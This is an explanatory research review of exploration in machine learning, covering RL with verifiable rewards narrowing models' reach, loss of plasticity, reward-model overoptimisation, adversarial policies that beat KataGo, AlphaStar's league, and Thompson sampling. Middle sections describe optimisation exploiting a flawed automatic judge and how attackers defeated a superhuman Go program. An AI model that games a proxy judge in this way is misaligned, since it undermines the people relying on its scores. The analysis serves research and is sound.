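Entropy falls when training rewards answers that were already probable, which is far more common, and rises when it rewards rare ones. In eight attempts, a correct solution with a probability of 30% appears at least once 94% of the time, but one with a probability of 0.1% appears only 0.8% of the time, so training almost never rewards it. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the rare solution's probability usually falls as the common solution's rises. The greedy gambler neglected machine B for much the same reason.

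Low entropy is only part of the problem, though. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output more random until its entropy matched the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the link between entropy and accuracy varies greatly from task to task. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), low entropy throughout training is associated with worse results, while a drop in the last few steps does little harm.

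### Can better training widen the search?

The simplest remedy is to make more attempts at each problem during training. An earlier project, ProRL, trained a small model for much longer than usual, but progress stopped after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted progress by raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. With 512 attempts, a solution with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each attempt turns up about 40% of the time.

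Other researchers reward the model for novelty. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes a bonus for attempts that look unusual in the model's internal representations. This bonus removed the loss at large k. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) bases the bonus on final answers. It also distinguishes trying many things during training from giving varied answers afterwards, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

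Training can also teach a model to do something it could not do before. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used programming puzzles that a small model never solved in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because every attempt scored zero. So they first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply until the model could solve the whole family of puzzles.

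Work from 2026 explains much of the disagreement. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model could solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found the losses among problems that the base model rarely solves.

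Chen and colleagues argue that models narrow because they keep training on problems they can already solve. One success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of around 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. Further training on such a problem can't improve pass@256, but it still narrows the model. Their method mostly skips these problems, and its pass@256 equalled or exceeded the base model's on all four test sets. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3%, was on a contest with only 30 problems, so it amounts to three more problems solved. The method lost some accuracy on the first try. On one of the harder sets, its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for a standard method.

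Size and starting point also matter. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and saw pass@1024 rise at first and then level off, while pass@1 kept climbing. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from a model that had not yet been trained on worked solutions to the training questions. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen.

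Large gains in reach still seem unusual among released models. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 of them with their starting models, all of which already wrote out long reasoning. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more reliably. Newly solved problems, minus newly lost ones, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. But Yang used only eight attempts per problem, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters, so this does not contradict the result at a trillion parameters.

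### Would several models have kept more variety?

Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that the loss is sometimes unavoidable. In Liu's mathematical model, training shifts probability among a fixed set of methods that all problems share. If each method solves some problems that no other method solves, any change that raises pass@1 must lower success on at least one problem. Methods A and B above are an example. The result doesn't hold if one method is at least as good as all the others on every problem, because training can then shift probability to that method without lowering success on any problem.

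Liu also shows that if each problem had its own policy, idealised training would never lower success on any problem. This gives some support to dividing a learner into parts. But a single model that learned to recognise which problems need A and which need B would get the same benefit, and in the example it would solve every problem on the first try.

The usual reward also doesn't encourage variety, because it depends on the average success of single attempts. With a reward for pass@k, a small increase in p would raise the reward by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. For k = 256, this factor is about 198 when p is 0.001 and almost zero when p is 1/8. A single learner trained on this reward would therefore work mainly on problems it rarely solves. The usual reward would still push each of ten separately trained models to favour A. Whether groups of language models search more widely in practice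 depends on how different their members are.

### Networks that can no longer learn

A network trained on one task after another may forget the earlier tasks. It may also become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In an early example from 2017, Achille and colleagues found that training a network on blurred pictures left it much less able to learn from sharp ones afterwards. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) recounts how other groups found similar effects over the next few years and gave them various names.

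In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) tested whether neural networks lose the ability to learn new tasks as training continues. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, even though the later tasks were no harder. The decline appeared with many network designs and training methods.

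A common kind of unit in such a network outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training shifts the unit's weights so that its input is negative for every picture, no error signal passes back through it and it cannot recover. The weights of other units grow large, which makes each update small in comparison, and many units come to respond in the same way. The network has lost the small, varied random weights that made it easy to train at the start.

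Dohare and colleagues found that *L² regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, helped a lot, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. Their method, *continual backpropagation*, resets a small fraction of the least-used units after each example, and it appeared to preserve the ability to learn, or plasticity, indefinitely. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proved that simple linear models do not lose plasticity and gave evidence that deep linear networks don't either. This suggests that the loss comes from the nonlinear units, which a network needs for most difficult tasks.

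The problem has since appeared in language models. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, models whose training kept entropy high were also easier to train on later tasks.

The target changed with every task, so a fixed target cannot explain Dohare and colleagues' result. Having one agent doesn't explain it either, because ten networks trained the same way on the same sequence would probably all decline. A group that regularly replaced its oldest networks with fresh ones would avoid this, but continual backpropagation makes the same kind of replacement inside one network, a few units at a time. Whether separate modules help a learner recover from a sudden disturbance is a different question, because the answer can depend on how the modules divide the rewards.

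### When the measure and the goal come apart

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In machine learning the measure is often a *proxy*, such as a program that predicts how people would rate an answer.

Suppose a program generates n answers, and an automatic judge picks the one with the highest score. An ordinary answer's true quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the judge scores it correctly. But one answer in a thousand is a worthless fake that scores 11 by exploiting a flaw in the judge. The chance that n answers include no fake is 0.999ⁿ, and the best of n ordinary answers has an average quality of 10n/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives the average quality of the winner.

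| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

The score rises all the way down the table. True quality rises with it at first, because a little selection mostly finds good answers, but heavy selection mostly finds bad answers that the judge scores highly. Someone who tested the judge on a few dozen answers would probably conclude that it was excellent.

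In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human judgements would have been too slow and expensive to collect, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" model instead. They trained a proxy on the gold model's judgements, trained a language model to score well on the proxy, and then scored the language model's outputs with the gold model. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose with the square root of the *KL divergence* between the trained model and its starting point, then declined. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. While the score was rising, four times the divergence produced about twice the gain.

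In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump-shaped curve in systems that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate proxy model. Researchers have since studied how far training can safely go with a given amount of preference data.

Sharing the work among several agents does nothing to prevent this. If ten agents each write 100 answers and the judge picks the best of the 1,000, the result is the same as in the last row of the table. Ten agents may even do more harm than one, because together they give the judge more answers to choose from.

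A second judge helps if it has different flaws. Suppose one answer in a thousand fools each judge, independently, and the program rates each answer by the lower of its two scores and picks the highest-rated one. Only one answer in a million fools both judges, so with 1,000 answers the winner's average quality is nearly 10. If both judges learned from the same data and share a flaw, the second adds nothing. A single agent can use the lower score as its utility function, so the benefit comes from a better target and doesn't require two agents with separate goals.

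### A superhuman Go program loses to a bad player

KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly in general.

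In the most effective attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo treats the group as safe and responds too late to save it. This worked even when KataGo examined as many as ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player though far weaker than KataGo, learned the method and won convincingly without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs.

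KataGo's developers responded with *adversarial training*, adding positions from the attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an updated attacker still won 65% of its games against the version of December 2023. The developers added positions from that attacker too, but a further attacker won 56% against the version of May 2024, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move. Adversarial training had made the attack harder but had not removed the weakness. The new attacks still relied on rings, with different shapes inside them that a human would handle easily.

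KataGo learned to beat players like itself, which is a narrower goal than beating any opponent. Its self-play training involved two players, but both were copies of KataGo, and neither was likely to try a plan that made no sense against a competent opponent.

### Protected only where trouble is expected

Engineers and biologists had long known of this kind of weakness. In the late 1990s, Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* described systems that design or evolution has tuned to perform well despite particular hazards. These systems are efficient and withstand those hazards, but they are extremely sensitive to design flaws and to shocks that nobody planned for. The 2013 review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* gives the example of complex organisms, which cope with large changes in their surroundings but can die when a microbe attacks the machinery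 that lets them cope.

Carlson and Doyle used a model of forest fires, and a simpler version shows the idea. Suppose a hundred trees stand in a row, and the owner can cut four gaps. A spark sets one tree alight and the fire spreads until it reaches a gap. With evenly spaced gaps, the trees stand in five blocks of 20, and every fire burns 20 trees. Now suppose 98% of sparks land among the 20 trees nearest a road. The best plan is to put all four gaps there, which makes four blocks of 5 and leaves one block of 80. The average loss drops to

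0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 80 = 6.5 trees.

If the road closes and sparks become equally likely everywhere, the tuned forest loses an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 80 = 65 trees per fire, while the evenly divided forest still loses 20. The owner made no mistake given the forecast, but putting more gaps near the road left fewer in the rest of the forest.

Go programs resemble the forest model in some respects. A program trained by self-play learns from positions that arise in its own games, and these seldom include large rings of stones. The comparison explains how a program can be superhuman in ordinary games and fail badly in a few strange ones, though it does not prove that neural networks follow the forest model.

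Several decision-makers may do better in this case. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) divides the forest among owners who each look after their own trees. As the number of owners grows, the firebreaks follow the expected lightning pattern less closely, and the forest is more robust when that pattern changes. However, this protection comes from the owners being less coordinated, and a single owner who doubted the expected pattern could also space the firebreaks more evenly.

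### Training against a league

The best-known attempt to train an agent against deliberately varied opponents is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built for the video game StarCraft II and Vinyals and colleagues described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). Ordinary self-play can cycle between strategies in such a game. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a player that trains only against its latest copy may keep switching from one to the next, losing its ability to counter the earlier ones.

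DeepMind kept a league of past and present players. The *main agents* were meant to become strong against everyone, so they played both old and current players, and more often those that tended to beat them. *Main exploiters* only had to beat the current main agents, by any trick that worked. *League exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. DeepMind restarted the exploiters from time to time so that they would look for new tricks. Like Wang's attacker, an exploiter didn't need to be a good player in general, but here the main agents learned from the games they lost to it.

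AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the game's top rank, with all three playable races and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. During training, the league was a real multi-agent system whose members had conflicting goals. It produced three finished players, one for each race, and each was a separate network that played alone with the single goal of winning. The other agents provided a wider range of opponents, which brought the training target closer to the one DeepMind wanted.

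AlphaStar's rank is also weak evidence that it could have withstood an attack like the one on KataGo, which lost despite outranking every human. The 2024 Go study tested a related remedy by training attackers and defenders against each other over several rounds. The defenders learned to stop the attackers they had faced, but a newly trained attacker could still beat them.

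## Does giving rival hypotheses a share of the decisions restore exploration?

An agent that maximises expected utility averages over its hypotheses, so a single hypothesis with enough weight can stop it from ever trying an action by predicting disaster. Scott Garrabrant's essay series *Geometric Rationality* (2022) proposes instead that each hypothesis determine a share of the agent's decisions equal to its probability. Some decisions will then follow hypotheses on which the action is safe, so the agent will eventually try it and see what happens.

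### Three ways to turn beliefs into an action

Garrabrant's agent chooses an action each day, receives a reward, and looks no further ahead than the next reward. It has several hypotheses about its environment. Hypothesis h has probability w(h) on the evidence so far, and it predicts an average reward r(h, a) for action a. Call an action the *favourite* of h if it would bring the highest reward were h true, and let p(a) be the total probability of all the hypotheses whose favourite is a. The three rules are:

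- *Averaging*: take the action with the largest Σ w(h) × r(h, a), summed over the hypotheses.
- *Plurality*: take the action with the largest p(a).
- *Geometric averaging*: give each action a probability q(a), chosen to make the product of all the terms q(favourite of h)^w(h) as large as possible, then draw an action at random with those probabilities.

The product in the third rule is a geometric average of the chance that the agent does what would be best under each hypothesis. In this invented case, the three rules give three different answers:

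| Action | Reward if H1 is true (probability 0.5) | Reward if H2 is true (0.3) | Reward if H3 is true (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3.1 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4.0 |

Averaging picks C, because the stakes are highest under the least likely hypothesis. Plurality picks A, the best option under the most likely hypothesis. Geometric averaging picks A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

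To see why, collect the hypotheses that share a favourite and take logarithms. The third rule then maximises Σ p(a) log q(a). Since log x is never more than x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1,

Σ p log q − Σ p log p = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = 1 − 1 = 0.

No choice of q beats q = p, so the agent should take each action with the probability that it is the best one. This is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments in medical trials. The agent can do this without maximising any product. It draws one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, updates the probabilities on the result and draws again.

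Garrabrant reads the result as proportional representation. Plurality resembles an election in which the largest party takes every seat, while under Thompson sampling a hypothesis with 20% of the probability gets 20% of the turns. Using a product prevents the agent from shutting any hypothesis out completely, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

*Geometric rationality* is Garrabrant's name for a family of methods that tend to maximise a geometric average. The family includes Thompson sampling and *Kelly betting*, a rule for how much money to stake, in which the hypotheses share money instead of turns. Suppose a gambler has $100 and can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. To maximise average winnings, the gambler would stake all $100 on heads. Dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails. This is equivalent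 to betting $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake.

### Wolves in the forest

Suppose an agent can take a road, which gives a reward of 0.5, or a forest path, which gives 0.9. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the true hypothesis and 0.6 to one that is identical except that it wrongly predicts wolves in the forest, which would reduce the reward there to 0.

The forest's average reward is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.5 for the road, so an agent that averages over the hypotheses takes the road. An agent that follows the plurality takes it too, by 0.6 to 0.4. Both hypotheses predict the same reward for the road, so walking along it never changes their probabilities, and under either rule the agent never enters the forest. Under Thompson sampling, it has a 0.4 probability of entering the forest each day until its first trip, which refutes the wolf hypothesis. The chance that it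 still hasn't gone after ten days is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

The usual fix for the first two rules is some random exploration. If the agent explores at a constant rate it will discover the truth, but it will also go on making random choices for ever. It could explore less and less instead, say with probability 1/t on day t. These probabilities add up to infinity, so it never stops exploring altogether. But suppose the false hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of exploring on those particular days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1. Even if exploring always means entering the forest, the probability that the agent never does so on any of those days is

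(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29.

In that case the wolf hypothesis never makes a wrong prediction. It also determines what the agent does on every day whose number is a power of two, and those might be the only days that matter. Reducing exploration more slowly doesn't solve the problem, because for any exploration rate that shrinks to zero, there is some sparse set of days on which the chances of exploring add up to a finite number.

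Thompson sampling has no exploration schedule. On most days the forest is the best choice under both hypotheses, so the agent goes there. On day 2 the best choice differs between them, and the agent tests the wolf hypothesis with probability 0.4. If it doesn't, it has the same chance of testing it on day 4, and again on day 8.

The same reasoning applies more generally. Suppose one action is better than another by some fixed margin, but a false hypothesis ranks them the other way round. The false and true hypotheses must then disagree about the reward of at least one of the actions. As long as both keep some probability, Thompson sampling sometimes takes each action, so it keeps collecting evidence that distinguishes the two hypotheses. As the false hypotheses lose probability, it increasingly chooses the same action, and exploration declines without anyone having to set a rate.

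The comparison is a little unfair to maximisers, because Garrabrant's averaging rule ignores the value of what the agent would learn from a trip. An agent that plans ahead would enter this forest if it valued tomorrow's reward at least about half as much as today's. But planning doesn't help against the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter, under which AIXI never deviates from a fixed policy because the risk of permanent ruin seems too high. If the threatening environment has a probability of 10/11, Thompson sampling still draws a different environment about once in eleven draws. The first time one of those environments calls for a deviation, the agent deviates and finds out whether the threat is real.

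### How far the guarantee reaches

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that Thompson sampling works in a much wider range of environments than roads and forests. Their agent can consider any countable list of possible environments, including all computable ones, as long as the true environment is on the list. The environments may be random, be partly hidden from the agent and change over time.

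Their version of Thompson sampling draws an environment, follows the best policy for it over a whole *effective horizon*, then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry nearly all the weight in the agent's discounted sum of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, 44 steps carry 99% of the weight. The expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero over time, which is called *asymptotic optimality in mean*. Orseau proved that AIXI lacks this property, whatever its prior.

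An agent may need to keep one hypothesis for several steps when a reward takes several steps to reach. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, describe two environments, one that gives a reward only after k consecutive A's and another only after k consecutive B's. An agent that redraws its hypothesis at every step in effect chooses between A and B at random, so it needs about 2ᵏ steps to produce an unbroken run, or about a million steps when k = 20. A maximiser that plans ahead commits to one letter and knows which environment it is in after 20 steps.

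Commitment can also lead the agent into mistakes. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, a two-step detour gives no reward now but might start to at some unknown future time. The agent can never rule this out, so it keeps going back to check. Once it has taken the first step, it also takes the second, even though turning back would be better if the detour is still worthless. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value halfway through each such check is at least 0.045 below the optimum. These mistakes become rarer but never stop, so Thompson sampling misses the stricter standard, which requires the gap itself to go to zero and stay there.

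The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the guarantee about regret still depends on recoverability, which means that the reward lost in repairing past mistakes keeps shrinking. This condition is harder to satisfy than it sounds. With ordinary geometric discounting the agent's horizon never lengthens, so the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery. A finite environment in which the agent can always get from any state to any other does not satisfy the condition under geometric discounting, but it does if the horizon grows with time.

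Like other asymptotically optimal agents, one that uses Thompson sampling has no reason to avoid traps. Thompson sampling also doesn't help when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. If they all predict wolves, the agent will take the road whichever one it draws.

### The suitcase lock

A reader of Garrabrant's essay objected that Thompson sampling is too much of a perfectionist. Suppose a suitcase has a six-digit lock. Each round, the agent can try a combination, which gives 10 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, or it can pass, which gives 9. There are a million combinations, all equally likely, so a guess is worth

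(1 × 10 + 999,999 × 1)/1,000,000 = 1.000009.

Passing is worth nearly nine times as much as entering a combination, but Thompson sampling never passes, because passing isn't the best action under any single hypothesis. Each hypothesis names one combination, and if that combination is right, entering it gives 10, while passing gives 9.

Guessing does teach the agent something, but the reward it gives up takes millions of rounds to recover. An agent that crosses off the failures needs about 500,000 tries on average, each of which gives 8 less than passing, for a total loss of about 4 million. Knowing the combination brings in only 1 extra per round, so the agent needs roughly another 4 million rounds to break even. The objection also holds if the agent can test a combination whenever it passes, while still collecting 9. Guessing for reward then has no advantage, even for learning, until the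 combination is known, but Thompson sampling still does it every time.

Leike and colleagues had already published a very similar example. One slot machine always pays slightly less than 1, and exactly one of n others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. The sensible policy for an impatient player is to stay with the first machine, but Thompson sampling tries about n/2 of the others before it finds the one that pays 1. With 1,000 other machines and a first machine that pays 0.999, staying with the first machine for 1,000 rounds loses a total of 1 compared with always playing the best machine, and Thompson sampling loses about 500.

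Plurality never passes either, so the geometric average isn't the cause. Both rules fail because they reduce each hypothesis to its best action, which discards how good the second-best action was. The agent could instead bargain over the rewards themselves, by maximising the product of its expected rewards under each hypothesis. This gives the right answer in the suitcase case, where always passing guarantees 9 under every hypothesis and guessing at random yields barely more than 1 under each.

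The result of bargaining over rewards depends on which reward counts as zero. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, action A gives 10 and B gives 5. Under the second, A gives 0 and B gives 1. If the agent takes A with probability q, the product of the two expected rewards is (5 + 5q)(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0, so the agent never takes A. If it instead measures the first hypothesis's rewards from their worst outcome, 5, the product becomes 5q(1 − q), and it takes A half the time. Subtracting 5 from every reward under one hypothesis would not change the choice of an agent that maximises expected reward. Thompson sampling avoids the problem because it works with probabilities of taking the best action, and the zero point of a probability is fixed.

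### Where averaging should stop

The suitcase problem has a simpler solution, which is to replace the million hypotheses with one that makes all million combinations equally likely. Under that hypothesis, the best action is to pass until the combination is revealed, so Thompson sampling switches from never passing to always passing until then. The agent's beliefs about the lock are the same as before, so the change in behaviour comes entirely from how those beliefs are grouped into hypotheses.

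Unlike an ordinary maximiser, an agent using Thompson sampling can act differently depending on how its uncertainties are grouped into hypotheses, because it averages within each hypothesis and shares turns between them. If all the uncertainties go inside a single hypothesis, the agent is an ordinary maximiser again and may never enter the forest. If each possibility is its own hypothesis, the agent may never stop guessing combinations. Garrabrant thinks the right boundary depends on the context and offers no general rule. More than three years later, in *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), Richard Ngo still called how to draw it in a principled way "a big question".

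Leike and colleagues remark that the agent's overall average of its hypotheses can itself be a hypothesis. This allows a compromise in which the agent gives that average almost all the probability and behaves like an ordinary maximiser that occasionally follows a more specific guess. Suppose the average gets 99% in the suitcase case and the million separate combinations share the remaining 1%. While the combination is unknown, the agent passes in 99 rounds out of 100 and earns about 8.92 a round, but it learns more slowly because it tries a combination only once in a hundred rounds. The theorem still holds, because the true environment has some probability of its own.

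Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) applies the boundary to a different problem. Under *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, an agent chooses a whole plan in advance using its initial probabilities. Suppose the agent is equally unsure whether people value puppies or rainbows, and will soon find out. It scores 90 for making puppies if people value puppies, and 100 for making rainbows if they value rainbows. Suppose also that, whichever hypothesis is true, what the agent would have done under the other one counts as much as what it actually does. Then the plan "always make rainbows" has an expected score of 100, while the plan "find out, then make what people value" has 95. Averaging in advance therefore favours the plan that ignores what the agent learns.

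Demski instead proposes letting the hypotheses bargain, starting from what an agent that does learn would have done, possibly by Thompson sampling. The agent departs from that starting point only if the change is an improvement under every hypothesis, and it picks the change with the largest product of gains. Here any gain for rainbows is a loss for puppies, so the agent keeps to the plan of finding out first. Weighting each hypothesis by its probability reduces, but doesn't remove, the effect of how one groups them. The proposal also fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites, because no change can be an improvement under both, so that pair blocks every bargain among the others.

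One commenter replied that always making rainbows is correct under these assumptions. That depends on whether the agent should maximise its best estimate of people's values or protect them against errors in that estimate.

### Is this a multi-agent design?

The hypotheses in Thompson sampling differ only in their factual claims, so they are not subagents with separate goals. They also do not communicate with each other, and not being drawn has no effect on a hypothesis.

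Ortega and Braun nevertheless arrived at the same rule by starting from many agents. They imagine a designer who has a set of expert controllers, each built for one possible environment, and wants a single machine that behaves as much as possible like the right expert without knowing which one that is. They measure the difference between the machine and the expert in bits. Minimising the average difference leads to the same sum, Σ p log q, and so to the same rule. The machine picks an expert with the probability that its environment is the true one, and does what that expert would do.

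They also found a mistake that a machine built this way has to avoid. Suppose one expert always chooses A, the other always chooses B, and they are equally likely to be right. The machine randomly draws the first expert and chooses A. If it then treated its own choice as evidence, it would become certain of the first expert's environment without having observed anything, because only that expert would have chosen A. It must update only on what the environment does in response. This is one way the experts differ from colleagues, who might learn something from one another's choices, because here the choice came from a random draw.

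In a simulated 7 × 7 grid with areas that were easy to enter and hard to leave, the machine reached an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.31 for the best of three settings of a standard learning method. The machine was slower at the start.

It is also possible to describe Thompson sampling with no experts or votes at all. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, showed that for two options it solves a single minimisation problem in every round. Let x be the expected reward of the next choice, which the agent controls by mixing the two options, and let M be the expected reward of an agent that knew which option was better. Thompson sampling chooses x to minimise

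(M − x)² + νx.

The first term is the square of the expected regret and pushes the agent towards the option that looks better. The second term pushes it away with strength ν, which measures how much reward the agent could lose by not knowing which option is better. Formally, ν is the covariance between the difference in reward and a variable that is +1 if the first option is better and −1 if the second is.

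In the wolves example, the forest's expected reward is 0.36 and the road's is 0.5, so x must lie between them. M is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, and ν is 0.432. The minimum is at x = 0.66 − 0.432/2 = 0.444, which the agent achieves by entering the forest 40% of the time, as before. Halving ν moves the minimum to 0.552, which is higher than the agent can reach, so the agent takes the road every day and never learns. Qu and colleagues proved that any multiplier on ν other than 1 leads to this kind of permanent ignorance under some prior.

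A single optimiser can use this formula, but it would not be an expected utility maximiser in the usual sense. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its options, so an expected utility maximiser never needs to randomise. The formula's squared term, however, can make a mixture strictly better than either option alone. The wolves example therefore requires a different objective or a longer time horizon, and one agent can have either.

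Treating the problem as optimisation also shows where Thompson sampling can be improved. Qu and colleagues computed the policy that minimises the total squared regret over all future rounds, and on a problem with two slot machines it had over 30% less regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. Thompson sampling keeps trying the machine that looks worse until no doubt remains that the other is better, even when the better-looking machine's payoff is the more uncertain of the two. In such cases, playing the better-looking machine would bring both more reward and more information, so their simple fix is to set ν to zero.

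When many quantities are unknown, Thompson sampling has the opposite fault and explores too little, according to recent theory described in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025). The paper studies a variant that adds a bonus for hypotheses that predict high rewards, which gives them more than their proportional share of the decisions.

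## Does splitting a learner into modules help it explore and adapt?

The parts of a modular learner have different goals, whereas the competing hypotheses in Thompson sampling all serve a single goal. In simulations, modular learners have needed very little deliberate exploration and have adapted well to sudden changes. It is less clear whether the separate goals are the reason.

### How the modules choose an action

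Each module i learns a value Qᵢ(a) for every action a from its own reward, and the agent takes the action with the largest sum of these values. Suppose an animal with a food module and a water module can go left to food, right to water, or up to a place with some of both:

| Action | Food module (hungry) | Water module | Sum (hungry) | Food module (fed) | Sum (fed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
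| Right | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Up | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

The hungry animal moves up, although neither module ranks that action first. After a meal, the food module's values fall to a quarter of what they were, and the animal moves right.

The food module also learns from the trip to the right. In *Q-learning*, the method used here, each module responds to a move by shifting its value for that move towards

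reward received + γ × highest value of any action from the new position,

where γ is the discount factor. The rule works whether or not the module favoured the move. If there happens to be food near the water, the food module learns about it from a move that it had valued at only 0.25.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a modular learner explores because actions that exploit what one module has learned also explore for the others. As needs rise and fall, different modules dominate the sum, and the agent visits new places without random moves or a novelty bonus.

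### Four needs on a grid

The test used a simulated creature on a grid with a different resource around each of four points, ten squares apart. The creature saw the 3 × 3 block of squares around it and its own four internal levels. It started in the middle, where it could see almost none of any resource. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step, so a level at its target would take 1,250 steps to run out. Each creature had one life of 30,000 steps and had to learn while its supplies ran down.

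Each module's reward was the decrease in the square of its own shortfall. Reducing a shortfall from 3 to 2 earned 9 − 4 = 5, but reducing it from 1 to 0 earned only 1, which gave urgent needs more influence. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.5 for both learners because it worked best for the monolithic one.

Both learners began by moving entirely at random, and the share of random moves then fell steadily to 1%. The researchers varied the length of this decline from one step to 10,000, which gave each learner between roughly 300 and 5,250 random moves in its lifetime. They scored each learner by how far its levels were from their targets in the second half of its life, after the decline had ended. The monolithic learner did better the longer the decline lasted. The modular learner did about equally well at every length, and with the shortest decline it matched or beat the best monolithic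 learners.

In another test, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through the creature's life. None of the networks had encountered such a value before, and the creature could not change it. The creature still had to look after its other three needs. Over 50 runs of each design, the modular learner kept those needs close to their targets, while the monolithic learner's levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

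*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023) reports simulations by the same four researchers in a wider range of environments. Modular agents again explored without outside prompting. They were also more robust to changes in the environment over time, and they kept their needs in balance as the number of conflicting needs grew. The researchers attributed these last two advantages to the agents' exploration and to a more efficient representation of the problem.

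*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives an example of why modules can represent a problem more efficiently. A rabbit on a 5 × 5 grid has to find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be in 25 places, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 situations. A module that only avoids the wolf can ignore the food, and one that only finds food can ignore the wolf, so each faces 625. Simpkins and Isbell report that a modular learner beat a single one in Sprague and Ballard's earlier work on this problem. In Dulberg's 2022 experiments, however, every module received all the observations, so each network had to learn which ones to ignore.

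### Other explanations for the advantage

The formula for the monolithic learner's reward may explain part of its trouble when the fourth level was fixed. With d₁ to d₄ for the distances from the four targets, that reward was the fall in

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴).

Suppose three needs are each 1 below target and the fourth is on target. Bringing one of the three up to its target then gives a reward of √3 − √2, or about 0.32. If the fourth level is stuck at 20, its distance from target, d₄, is 15, and d₄⁴ is 50,625. The same improvement then gives a reward of √50,628 − √50,627, or about 0.002, roughly 140 times less. A module would receive a reward of 1 in either case.

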